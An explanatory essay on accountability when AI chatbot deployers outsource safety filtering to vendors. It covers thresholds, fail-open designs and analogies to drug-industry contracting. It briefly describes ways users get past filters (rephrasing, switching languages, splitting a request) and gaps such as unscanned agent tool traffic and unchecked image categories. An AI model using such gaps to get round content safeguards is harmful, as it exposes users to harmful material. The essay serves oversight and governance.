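# Who is accountable when AI safety filtering is outsourced to vendors

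## What is outsourced: the filter, the vendor and the deployer

A safety filter is software that scores what people type into an AI system, or what the system answers, for harmful content, and then allows, flags or blocks it. Most filters are classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories. The deployer is the company that offers an AI product, such as a chatbot, to users. It can build its own filter or get one from another company, the filter vendor. It often gets the underlying language model from another company too, the model provider, which is sometimes also the filter vendor.

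When a bought filter misses harmful material, it is not obvious whether the vendor or the deployer is accountable. The vendor made the classifier, the deployer decided how strictly to apply it, and neither usually sees everything the other did. The first step in working out who is accountable is to look at what happens to a single message.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a company (the deployer) runs a homework helper on a rented language model, and a student asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The message goes to the company's server, which sends it to an input filter. The filter returns a number for each category of harm, such as 0.30 for advice on illegal acts and 0.05 for self-harm (invented figures). The deployer's code compares these numbers with a cut-off of 0.50. Both are lower, so the message goes on to the model.

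The model writes an answer naming the combinations that give off toxic gas. An output filter then scores the answer 0.55 for advice on illegal acts, which is over the cut-off, so the deployer's rule takes effect. The rule might replace the answer with a standard refusal, hold it for a human reviewer, or show it anyway and keep a record. The student sees only an answer or a refusal, with no sign of which step produced it.

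The last step is the release decision, which determines whether an answer reaches the public. Software makes it by following a rule that the deployer wrote or left at the vendor's default. OpenAI tells developers who use its moderation service to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

Products run these steps in different orders. OpenAI lets a deployer request an answer and its scores together. The model then writes the answer whatever the prompt's score, and only the deployer's code can hold it back. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a prompt that fails the check returns an error, and a blocked answer normally comes back empty with a marker showing that the filter stopped it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Microsoft estimates that each check takes about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

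That delay matters because many chat products stream answers, showing the text as the model writes it. OpenAI returns its scores for a streamed answer only once the answer is complete, so a deployer that streams straight to the screen shows the text before it can judge it. Microsoft checks a streamed answer while it is being generated and cuts it off when it detects a problem, but the user may already have read part of it.

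### Scores, severity levels and thresholds

Filters grade content by confidence or by severity. OpenAI's service returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, including harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm. The score is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in the category, not a measure of how bad it is, so a crude but trivial insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Microsoft's filter instead rates the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high.

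The threshold is the score or level at which the deployer's rule acts. Microsoft's definitions include, as an example of low-severity self-harm content, a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. With the same classifier, that message reaches the model if the threshold is medium, but the filter blocks it if the threshold is low.

Microsoft's overview labels these settings the wrong way round. Under Microsoft's own rule, a low threshold blocks the most content because it catches everything from low severity upward, yet the overview labels it "least restrictive". It labels the high threshold, which catches only the most severe content, "most restrictive". A version from November 2025 correctly described filtering at low, medium and high severity as the strictest setting. A deployer that relied on the current labels to tighten its filter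 would loosen it instead. If harm followed, both Microsoft and the deployer would have contributed to the mistake.

A score of 0 can also mean that the filter did not check the content. Seven of OpenAI's thirteen categories, including sexual content involving minors, work on text only. If a deployer sends an image alone, the service returns 0 for those categories, the same score a harmless item might get. OpenAI has a separate classifier for images of child abuse, but only approved organizations can use it.

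### Two kinds of error

A filter's miss rate (false negative rate) is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of harmless items it flags. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, describes how a high miss rate on a social platform leaves users exposed to hate speech, while a high false alarm rate silences legitimate speech.

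Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that at a threshold of 0.8 the filter flags 70 harmful messages and 50 harmless ones. The miss rate is 30% and the false alarm rate is 50 out of 9,900, or about 0.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter might flag 90 harmful messages and 400 harmless ones, which lowers the miss rate to 10% and raises the false alarm rate to about 4%. Because harmless messages are so much more numerous, they now make up about four in five of the messages flagged. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many harmful messages get through and how many ordinary users get a refusal.

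Both rates depend on the material being filtered. NVIDIA estimated false alarms for its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) by running the filter on three ordinary test sets of images and questions, assuming every item was harmless, and counting the flags. The filter flagged 6% of one set, 3% of another and 0.1% of the third, so a vendor's published figure may not hold for a deployer's own users.

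### When the filter gives no result

A hosted filter can go down or take too long to reply. A system that fails open then lets content through unfiltered, which exposes users for as long as the fault lasts. A system that fails closed blocks the content, which can take the product offline for everybody.

Microsoft's filter fails open. If it cannot finish in time, the request still completes with the usual success code, and the only trace is an error entry in the filter results. Microsoft advises deployers to check for that entry, and a deployer whose code doesn't will unknowingly show unfiltered answers. Cloudflare, a network company, sells a filter for traffic between applications and AI models that fails closed if the deployer has set any category to block. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the request then does not go through when the classifier does not respond. OpenAI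 leaves the choice to the deployer. Its service returns an error in place of the scores, and its sample programs stop when they receive one. A developer who copies the sample gets a product that fails closed, while one who leaves out the check may get a product that fails open.

### Three ways to obtain a filter

A deployer can call a hosted classifier over the internet, use the filter built into the platform that runs its language model, or download a classifier and run it itself. This choice largely determines what the deployer controls and what the vendor controls.

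| | Hosted classifier | Filter built into the platform | Downloaded classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in 2026 | OpenAI's moderation service | Microsoft's Azure filter | Mistral AI's Shieldstral |
| Who sets the threshold | Vendor sets a default flag; deployer can apply its own cut-off to the scores | Deployer, within limits set by the vendor | Deployer |
| Who receives the text | Deployer and vendor | Deployer and platform | Deployer, plus any host it rents |
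| Who can change the classifier | Vendor | Vendor | Deployer |

With a hosted classifier, the deployer sends each message to the vendor and gets scores back. Hartmann and colleagues call this black-box access, meaning the buyer can query the model but cannot examine its workings. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no flag along with the scores, and a deployer that finds the flag too strict or too lax can set its own cut-offs. But the deployer does not control the model that produces the scores. OpenAI plans to upgrade it continuously and warns that policies tied to particular scores may need recalibrating. A deployer that keeps its cut-off at 0.5 could therefore let through more harmful content after an upgrade.

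A built-in filter comes with the language model. Microsoft applies one to every model it sells directly on Azure, except audio models, with defaults of medium for text and low for image generators. Deployers cannot edit the default configuration, but they can replace it with their own and set each harm category to low, medium or high. Switching a category off requires Microsoft's approval. Since the platform must receive the prompt to run the model, the filter adds no new recipient. Microsoft says it does not store prompts or answers for filtering, or train the filter on them without consent, though it separately monitors customers' use for breaches of its terms.

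The deployer's freedom to configure the filter also creates gaps. A developer can attach a different configuration to a single request, which overrides the deployment's setting for that request. Agents, which are models that act through other software, use their own configuration instead of the underlying model's. In Microsoft's example, the agent's exchanges with tools aren't scanned for violent content, even though the underlying model has a violence filter, because the agent's configuration covers such content only in the user's messages and the final answer.

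A downloaded classifier runs on machines that the deployer owns or rents. Shieldstral, released in August 2026, fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and its license permits commercial use. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the deployer writes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The model gives a raw number to each reply, *y* for yes and *n* for no, and the safety score is e^y / (e^y + e^n). The deployer chooses the question and the threshold, and no vendor can alter the deployer's copy.

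A deployer that runs its own copy of a filter also takes on the upkeep. OpenAI, which publishes the downloadable filter gpt-oss-safeguard, does not receive the data that deployers run through their copies and does not help them with setup or debugging. A downloaded filter can combine the work of several firms. NVIDIA made its Nemotron filter by further training Google's Gemma model, partly on examples generated by other companies' models. A deployer can instead have a hosting firm run the filter. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems for supervising language models, ran Meta's Llama Guard 4 on Together AI's servers and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard through OpenRouter. A deployer that uses a filter this way has one vendor that made the classifier and another that operates it, and only the operator receives the messages from the deployer's users.

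### Why companies buy

Cost is one reason deployers outsource filtering. Hartmann and colleagues point out that human moderators are expensive, hard to scale up and exposed to distressing material. Automated services are cheap. OpenAI's is free, and checking a thousand messages of 500 characters each with Amazon's would have cost about 50 cents at the prices listed in their audit. Most deployers also lack the data and labor to build a comparable classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company trained its model on de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic examples, and for an earlier version it added 69,000 synthetic examples to improve the detection of hateful content alone.

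Building a filter for child abuse images is also legally difficult, because possessing them is a crime in most countries and a deployer cannot simply collect examples to train on. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI built its classifier with access to past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organization.

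Filters are also convenient. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski observe in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that engineers under time pressure like filters because they can leave the language model as it is, update the filter separately and use one set of filters for many products. The three work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI risk management and so gains when companies decide that a filter is not enough, but their account of the engineers' motives does not depend on that interest.

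It is harder to say how many AI products rely on a bought filter. Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find new child abuse images, which suggests heavy dependence on a few suppliers, though in image detection rather than chat. Hartmann and colleagues report that most major platforms automate much of their moderation, but this doesn't show how much of the software they buy. A company can also outsource filtering without deciding to buy a filter. If it rents a text model on Azure, it gets Microsoft's filter by default unless it obtains approval to switch it off.

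### The parties in the drug industry

Drug companies have hired outside firms for research, testing and manufacturing for decades, and regulators have standard names for the parties. In a clinical trial, the sponsor is the company that starts the trial and is responsible for it, and a contract research organization (CRO) is a firm the sponsor hires to carry out some or all of its duties. In manufacturing, the owner is the company that the product belongs to, and a contract facility is an outside plant or laboratory that makes or tests it. Manufacturers supplying the US market must follow current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the binding quality rules for making and testing drugs. CGMP requires a quality unit, which is a department with the authority to approve or reject each batch.

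A deployer is roughly like the sponsor or owner, and a filter vendor roughly like the CRO or contract laboratory. The analogy is weakest at the release decision, because a quality unit can hold a batch while it reviews the laboratory's results, whereas a chat product releases each answer within moments, based on a threshold set in advance.

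## Delegating a task without handing over the duty

A company that hires a filter vendor hands over a task, but not necessarily the duty to answer for the result. Responsibility means having a task to carry out. Accountability means having to answer to a regulator or the public for the result, whoever did the task. Liability means being legally required to pay or face a penalty when harm occurs.

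Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on three different companies. Suppose the homework helper tells a student how to mix two cleaners, and the gas injures the student. The filter vendor was responsible for scoring the answer and scored its risk too low. The deployer is accountable because it must explain to a regulator why it offered children a product that could do this. The model provider is liable because a court finds its model defective and orders it to compensate the family. In other cases, all three fall on one company.

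Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as an arrangement in which one party gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. By this definition, a deployer that publishes figures about its filter is accountable only if someone can question the figures and act on the answers. Drug regulators often call this kind of accountability "responsibility".

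### Two models in US drug law

In US clinical trials, a sponsor can hand over duties as well as tasks. Under federal regulation 21 CFR 312.52, a sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to a contract research organization (CRO) if it describes the transfer in writing. If it transfers only some, the document must describe each one, but if it transfers all of them, a general statement is enough. Any obligation that the document does not cover stays with the sponsor. The sponsor must also give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the CRO's name and address and a list of the transferred obligations.

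These obligations include choosing qualified investigators (the doctors who run the trial at each site), monitoring their work, and promptly telling the FDA and the investigators about significant new risks. A CRO that takes on an obligation must follow the regulations that apply to it, and faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails. Suppose a document transfers the monitoring of trial sites to the CRO but does not mention reports of side effects. If nobody reports a dangerous side effect, the sponsor has broken the rule, even if everyone assumed the CRO would do it. If the CRO neglects the monitoring, the FDA can act against the CRO.

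Section 312.52 does not state whether a sponsor remains responsible for an obligation it has properly transferred. Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an acting associate director at the FDA, said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* that sponsors keep ultimate responsibility for the quality and integrity of the data they submit. In FDAnews' *Sponsors' Delegation Won't Transfer Liability to CROs*, lawyer Elaine Tseng says delegation does not remove a sponsor's potential liability. These are the opinions of one official and one lawyer, but both suggest that a sponsor keeps more responsibility than the rule's wording implies.

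A drug company that outsources manufacturing must still decide whether to release the product. Under 21 CFR 211.22(a), in the eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, its quality unit is responsible for approving or rejecting drugs that another company makes, processes, packs or holds under contract. The FDA explains in 21 CFR 200.10(b), part of the eCFR's *Contract facilities (including consulting laboratories) utilized as extramural facilities by pharmaceutical manufacturers*, that it regards an outside plant or testing laboratory as an extension of the manufacturer's own facility. The company therefore cannot excuse a bad batch by saying that an outside laboratory passed it.

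The contract facility must follow CGMP too. Under the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Processing, Packing, or Holding of Drugs*, a company that performs only some operations must follow the rules for those operations, and manufacturing includes testing and quality control. When a company breaks a rule, the FDA can act against the drug and against whoever was responsible for the failure. If a laboratory reports a contaminated batch as clean, and the owner's quality unit approves the batch despite many obvious errors in the report, the FDA can act against the laboratory for the test and against the owner for the approval. FDA guidance from 2016 likewise treats both owners and contract facilities as responsible for CGMP.

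### The international standard for trials

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards, adopted a new version of its guideline on clinical trials, E6(R3), in 2025. It came into effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. Under the text in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), a sponsor may transfer any or all of its trial activities but keeps "ultimate responsibility" for them, including for the participants' safety and the reliability of the data. This settles the point that 312.52 leaves open. As under the American rule, the sponsor keeps any activity that it has not specifically transferred.

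Under E6(R3), the sponsor should also assess whether a service provider is suitable before hiring it, and have access to information such as the provider's operating procedures and performance figures. The sponsor should oversee important work, including work that the provider subcontracts. The provider should manage the quality of its own work and report incidents that might affect participants or results. The amount of oversight should fit the trial's complexity and risks.

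The term "service provider" is broad. The University of California, San Francisco's summary *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes* (2026) lists central laboratories, data management vendors and vendors of electronic systems. A hosted safety filter would fit on that list. The rule on subcontractors would also suit a deployer that uses one company's classifier on another company's servers, because the deployer would have to oversee both.

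### The argument for keeping the deployer accountable

One argument for applying the same principle to AI filters is that the deployer makes decisions that can cause or prevent harm. It decides whether to offer the product and to whom, picks the vendor, sets the threshold and determines what happens when the filter is down. The user has no part in any of these decisions. A company that makes such choices and earns money from them should have to justify them. This argument is weaker for a deployer that rents a model on Azure and gets Microsoft's filter by default, since it may never have compared vendors. But it still chose to launch with that filter, and could have added another.

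*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) disputes a further premise, that the deployer alone sees the whole product. It argues that typically each company in a chain sees only the parts it manages, and nobody can observe all the components and their interactions. Its example is a mental health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee makes a passing complaint, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a crisis response, and the case ends in a formal report.

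The premise holds in a narrower form, because the deployer is the company best placed to notice that the product fails, though often not to find out why. In this example, the deployer may be unable to explain why the outside service flagged a crisis, but it can run the assembled chatbot, type in a mild complaint and discover that a formal report follows. The vendor of the crisis classifier cannot do that, because it never sees the report. Neumann and Singh accept that examining an application as a whole reveals its outcomes but not their causes.

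The remaining premise is that a duty companies can transfer will end up with whoever is least able to answer for it. Suppose that a filter has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $5 million, and that the vendor takes on the whole duty. A vendor with ample funds must charge at least $50,000 a year to cover the expected loss. A vendor with only $100,000 to lose has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest, so it can charge much less. A deployer that no longer answers for failures has a financial reason to accept the lower price, even though injured users could then recover at most $100,000 from the vendor.

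In AI the duty often moves in the other direction, from a strong vendor to a weak customer. Cobbe and colleagues describe how large providers offer smaller customers take-it-or-leave-it standard contracts and disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services. Here too, bargaining power decides who carries the duty, rather than the ability to prevent harm or pay for it. This premise therefore supports a rule that neither side can contract out of, but it does not by itself show that the deployer should carry the duty alone.

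### A small deployer, and two deployers with one filter

The argument is hardest to accept when the deployer is very small. Suppose a five-person company makes a homework helper and uses a filter from one of the largest technology firms. The company cannot examine the training data, repair the classifier or negotiate the contract. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain the "accountability horizon". They add that a provider with many customers depends little on any one of them, so a small customer has no leverage to see further.

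A team of five can't reasonably be expected to explain a defect inside the classifier, but it can be asked whether it tried the filter on messages that children actually write, why it chose its threshold, and what it did after the first complaint. It can also decline to launch. The drug standard supports this much, because E6(R3) ties oversight to the complexity and risks of the trial, not to the size of the sponsor. On that approach, a small company owes the same oversight as a large one for a product aimed at children. However, E6(R3) also assumes that the sponsor can get the information it needs from the provider. If every suitable filter vendor refuses to share it, the small deployer can only accept the terms or give up the product. US drug law eases the problem because the FDA can inspect a contract laboratory and reserves the right to tell the owner what it found, according to the eCFR.

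The argument is much stronger when two deployers use one filter for different audiences. Suppose a poison control centre uses the same filter as the homework helper, and both products produce an answer naming the cleaners that give off toxic gas. The filter scores both answers 0.55. Blocking the answer may be sensible for a child, but it could delay treatment if a nurse at the poison centre needs to know what a caller has inhaled. Even if the vendor had measured its miss rate and false alarm rate perfectly, no single threshold would suit both customers.

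The vendor can answer for whether the filter performs as described, but the deployer alone is responsible for judging whether that performance is good enough for its users. If the poison centre kept the vendor's default without asking its nurses to try it, the centre could not defend that decision by citing the vendor's excellent test results.

### What the vendor knows and controls

The main objection is that a rule aimed at the deployer punishes the wrong company, because the vendor has the knowledge and the control. Cobbe and colleagues made a version of this objection to the draft EU AI Act. Under the draft, a customer that used an AI service for an unintended purpose could have become responsible for training and testing duties it could not meet, while the developer that could meet them would have had no obligations. Cobbe and colleagues warned that this might encourage customers to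 pretend to comply and would effectively shield the developer.

A company that uses AI may also never learn of a risk, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why. Suppliers may withhold information, probably for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, and so appear only once the product is in use. A filter vendor might not know, for instance, that its classifier does badly on the slang of one deployer's teenage users.

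These points are good reasons to give the vendor duties of its own, but they do not show that the deployer's duty should shrink. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes keeping the user responsible and also holding suppliers responsible, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The FDA already does something similar when it holds laboratories responsible for the testing they do and owners for the approvals they give.

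When companies share a duty, there is a risk that each will blame the other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where standards are few and records are poor, so nobody can trace the point of failure and each participant can plausibly pass on the blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes outsourcing and the relations between providers, deployers and users among the conditions under which accountability for AI breaks down.

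If the law divides a single duty between the vendor and the deployer, some of it can end up with neither. If the vendor instead answers fully for its classifier and the deployer answers fully for the product, each can be at fault without reducing the other's fault. Under the drug rules, an obligation that the parties don't assign stays with the sponsor, and E6(R3) gives it to all the sponsors if a trial has several. An equivalent rule for filters would leave the deployer answering for any task that its contract with the vendor doesn't mention, such as checking for the error entry when Microsoft's filter fails open.

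### Who should face the rules

Few participants in the debate want to regulate only developers or only deployers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, leans toward regulating only deployers. It told the US government that regulators should focus on operators, the companies that deploy algorithms, because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, includes this comment but concludes that developers and deployers should both be accountable. NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on changes and actual effects.

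Cobbe and colleagues would allocate accountability by who does what in a particular chain, with special attention to the few firms on which many others depend. They offer no concrete scheme. Their approach would also require a regulator to know who supplies whom, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds relatively little research documenting these relationships.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, put more weight on the upstream companies. They compare three options: direct rules for companies that modify another firm's model, rules that make the original developer limit the risks of modification, and only guidance and clearer liability law. They recommend voluntary guidance and some requirements on the original developers. They would regulate downstream companies directly only where those companies could still raise risk to an unacceptable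 level.

One of their reasons is the number of companies involved. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Their analysis leaves out companies that use a model without modifying it, including many of the deployers that buy filters. But the point about numbers still applies to filters, because an inspector could examine a handful of large vendors far more easily than thousands of deployers.

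By 2026 the debate had turned to whether rules aimed only at downstream companies could make products less safe. The idea comes from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), which analyses a game between a company that builds a general AI model and a company that adapts it. In the simplest version, the upstream company sets the product's initial safety level, and the downstream company can then raise it. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, and the two share revenue that grows with the final safety level.

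Suppose each company earns 2 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without rules, each does best by adding 1 unit, so the final level is 2 and each makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3. If a regulator requires the downstream company alone to deliver a level of at least 1.8, the upstream company can add nothing, because the downstream company must still reach 1.8. The upstream company's profit rises to 3.6, while the downstream company's falls to 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36. The final safety level is 1.8, lower than the 2 reached without the rule.

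If the regulator instead requires 1.2 units of safety from the upstream company and a final level of 2.4, each company adds 1.2. Safety rises to 2.4, and each company makes a profit of 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36. Both gain because each can invest knowing that the other must too.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a weak downstream rule to a food safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but imposes no requirements on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. He wrote as the European Commission was preparing to enforce parts of the AI Act, which sets different requirements for model providers and companies that build applications. He notes that the model does not measure any existing law.

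The result depends on the upstream company being willing to invest in safety without being forced to. If buyers cannot tell a good filter from a poor one, a vendor may have little reason to invest, and a rule on deployers then has less vendor investment to reduce. Even so, the model gives a reason not to regulate deployers alone. Deployers can still be held accountable, provided that vendors face requirements as well.

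### How far the drug comparison holds

A filter vendor is more like a contract testing laboratory than a contract factory, because it examines what another company's system produced and returns a result. The deployer then decides what to do with that result. The division of duties in drug manufacturing, where the laboratory is responsible for its tests and the owner for its approval decision, therefore fits quite well. It fits less well when the filter blocks content itself, as Microsoft's does, because the vendor's software then also carries out part of the release decision.

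Users can also adapt to a filter. When it blocks a request, they can rephrase it, switch languages or spread it over several messages until something gets through. Unlike a laboratory method for detecting a contaminant in tablets, which will probably still work a year later, a filter can start to miss more even if neither the vendor nor the deployer has changed anything, so the deployer needs to keep checking it after approving it.

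A chat product releases answers too fast for anyone to review each one, so people can only approve or reject the rule for releasing them. That rule covers the choice of filter, its threshold, the categories it checks for, and whether answers still go out if the filter fails. The nearest equivalent of the quality unit would be a person or team at the deployer with the authority to approve the rule and to withdraw the product when the rule stops working.

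Drug contractors and filter vendors differ most in enforcement. A contract laboratory must follow CGMP, and the FDA can inspect it and act against it. Filter vendors have no comparable binding quality standard, and no inspector licenses them. The American rule for trials can let a sponsor transfer an obligation because the FDA can pursue the CRO that accepts it. A deployer that transferred its duty to a filter vendor would be passing it to a company that no regulator supervises for that work. Until a regulator does, E6(R3) is the safer rule to copy because it leaves ultimate responsibility with the company that hires the service provider.

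## Quality agreements: writing down who does what

A deployer that accepts full accountability for its product still has to agree with the vendor on who watches for outages, who tests the filter in Spanish, and who tells whom when a harmful answer gets through. Drug companies settle such questions in a written quality agreement, which is separate from the commercial contract and lists which party does each quality task. The FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016) explains how to write one.

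### What goes into the agreement

The FDA says most quality agreements have five parts: the scope of the service, definitions, a procedure for resolving disagreements, a division of the manufacturing activities, and rules for revising the document. The division of activities matters most. It can be a chart or prose, as long as it shows whether the owner, the contract facility or both will carry out each activity.

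When the contract facility is a laboratory, the agreement should specify how the laboratory will send the owner all its test results for consideration before the owner releases a product. It should also state who investigates results outside the permitted limits. Many laboratories work for several owners, so the agreement should specify when and how the laboratory tells each owner about problems that inspectors find.

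Most of this would suit a safety filter. Agreed definitions, for example, would have helped with Microsoft's mislabeled thresholds. If Microsoft and a customer had signed a document defining "low" as blocking everything from low severity upward, a wrong label on a web page would not have changed what the customer had ordered.

The FDA advises companies to keep the quality agreement separate from the commercial contract, or at least detachable from it, and to leave out price, confidentiality, delivery terms and limits on liability. *FDA Issues Final Quality Agreement Guidance* (Cormier, 2016), a legal commentary for drug companies, recommends a separate document partly because inspectors may read the quality agreement. Separation also affects who writes it. The FDA wants people from both companies' quality units to take part, and they are less likely than a sales team to trade a monthly test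 for a discount.

The guidance is only a recommendation. Cormier notes that no statute or regulation requires a quality agreement, although the rules do require a quality unit to have written procedures. The FDA said in its draft that the regulations do not explicitly require one, but left this out of the final version. Cormier also reports that the agreements were becoming standard practice and that more clients were asking for help with them. As a lawyer who drafts these agreements, Cormier has an interest in reporting demand for them, but not in admitting that they are optional.

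### Four cases where the agreement is no defense

Neither party can use a quality agreement to transfer its own legal duties. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical cases that follow patterns its investigators often see. It words its conclusions cautiously, saying what it "might" or "could" find.

In the first case, a facility makes an injectable drug with broken equipment, tarnished pipes and leaking seals. The quality agreement makes the owner responsible for maintaining and upgrading the equipment, but the owner has neglected it. The facility still violates CGMP because it keeps manufacturing in conditions that risk contamination when it could stop. The owner may also violate CGMP by failing to oversee how the facility makes its product.

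In the second case, a facility adds reclaimed powder to a prescription drug but leaves that step out of its batch records. The facility argues that the records meet the expectations in its quality agreement, but CGMP still requires records that match the actual process. The owner may also be at fault, because it agreed to the inadequate records and remains responsible for CGMP compliance.

In the third case, a testing laboratory repeatedly reports passing results when its analyses show failures. The owner's written procedure requires an audit of such laboratories every two years, but the owner has never audited this one. The laboratory is at fault for the false results, and the owner is at fault for failing to check the laboratory. A signed agreement does not excuse the owner from deciding properly whether to release the drug.

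The fourth case involves a questionable test method rather than a false report. A laboratory tests whether a new drug remains stable, using the method from the owner's approved drug application. Several results fall outside the limits, and repeat analyses sometimes suggest that the drug's concentration varies too much. The laboratory suspects its sample preparation but never clearly identifies the problem, and it keeps using the method. It argues that the method belongs to the owner. The FDA could still hold the laboratory responsible, because a laboratory must make sure its results are reliable whoever wrote the method. It could also cite the owner for failing to evaluate and monitor the laboratory.

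A fifth case, about an owner that refuses to approve a necessary change, belongs with change control.

### The laboratory cases with a filter

The two laboratory cases apply most easily to filters. Suppose a vendor reports each month that its filter misses 5% of harmful messages from children, while its own tests show 30%. The company behind the homework helper has a written policy of testing the filter twice a year but has never done so. On the FDA's reasoning, the vendor is at fault for the false figure and the company for not checking it. A test with only 100 harmful messages would probably have exposed the difference, since the filter would have missed about 30 instead of about 5.

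A deployer can also create a misleading result itself, for example by recording OpenAI's score of 0 for an unchecked image as a pass.

A deployer that writes its own test can also supply a flawed method. Suppose it rents a hosted classifier that applies any yes-or-no question the customer writes, and asks whether a message "encourages dangerous behavior". Two messages about bleach that differ only in punctuation score 0.35 and 0.65, on either side of the 0.50 cut-off. The vendor notices that this customer's scores are unstable and suspects the question's wording, but keeps returning scores without saying so. Like the laboratory, it could say that it only ran the customer's method. By the FDA's logic, the vendor should have investigated and warned the deployer, and the deployer should have tested the question on similar messages before relying on it.

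A laboratory is better placed than a filter vendor to notice such a fault because it knows the limits a drug must meet, while the vendor usually does not know which messages were really harmful. Microsoft, for example, says it does not store prompts or answers for filtering, so it would have no messages stored for that purpose to review. The agreement therefore has to specify which company keeps enough material to investigate a suspicious score.

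A drug company's quality agreement also differs legally from a deployer's agreement with a filter vendor, because it mostly records duties that already exist. CGMP requires a laboratory to produce reliable results even if the quality agreement never mentions that duty. Filter vendors have no equivalent quality rule, so the contract has to create their duties. If it doesn't oblige a vendor to investigate unstable scores, the vendor may have no specific duty to do so.

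### What filter vendors put in writing

A small deployer usually gets a vendor's standard terms and documentation instead of a negotiated agreement. These describe how the filter works in much more detail than how well it works. Microsoft's documentation covers categories, severity levels and error codes, but its filtering overview and 2026 guardrails page give no miss rate or false alarm rate and don't commit Microsoft to telling customers before it changes the classifiers. Microsoft invites customers to ask support to review persistent false alarms but doesn't say how long a review takes.

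Microsoft leaves much of the checking to the customer. An October 2024 version of its *Content filtering* says the company trained and tested its text filters in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. Customers must also check that their model has a filter, because Microsoft does not offer filtering for certain types of model on one of its deployment options.

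Microsoft's code of conduct also requires customers to give users a way to report abuse, respond reasonably to reports, and add safeguards suited to the product, including meaningful human oversight. For the homework helper, that means at least a report button and someone who reads the reports. On platforms such as Azure, Microsoft says it shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning and integration. A quality agreement would have to specify which company does each part, because each could take "shared" to mean that the other is handling a problem.

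AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its Bedrock Guardrails filter helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful content that combines text and images. That is a maximum, so a customer whose filter blocks half of such content could not use the figure to show that AWS had broken a promise. A school also could not use it to judge how well the filter would work on its own pupils' messages.

AWS divides security work more clearly. According to its *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS protects the infrastructure and responds to incidents in the Bedrock service itself, while customers control the protections they choose to add. But the filter could give a harmful answer a low score, and a child could read it, without a security breach and while the service runs normally. The division of security work does not settle who must report or correct this quality failure. AWS says it may also run automated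 detection for breaches of its acceptable use policy, but that policy may differ from the deployer's rules.

OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the customer than Microsoft does. It usefully warns that upgrades may require recalibration, but it does not tell deployers which upgrades will, or when.

Microsoft can be more exact when it takes on a financial risk. It promises to protect customers against certain copyright claims over what its AI services produce if they put specified safeguards in place. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets a deadline for each safeguard to be working, and usually gives existing customers six months to adopt a new one. For harmful content, the filtering overview offers best practices, such as checking for the error entry that shows the filter didn't run, but it sets no deadlines and Microsoft promises nothing in return to customers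 who follow them.

Documentation is also a weak substitute for an agreement because the vendor can edit it without the deployer's consent, as Microsoft's threshold labels show. A signed agreement with rules for revision would at least let the deployer show which description it had relied on.

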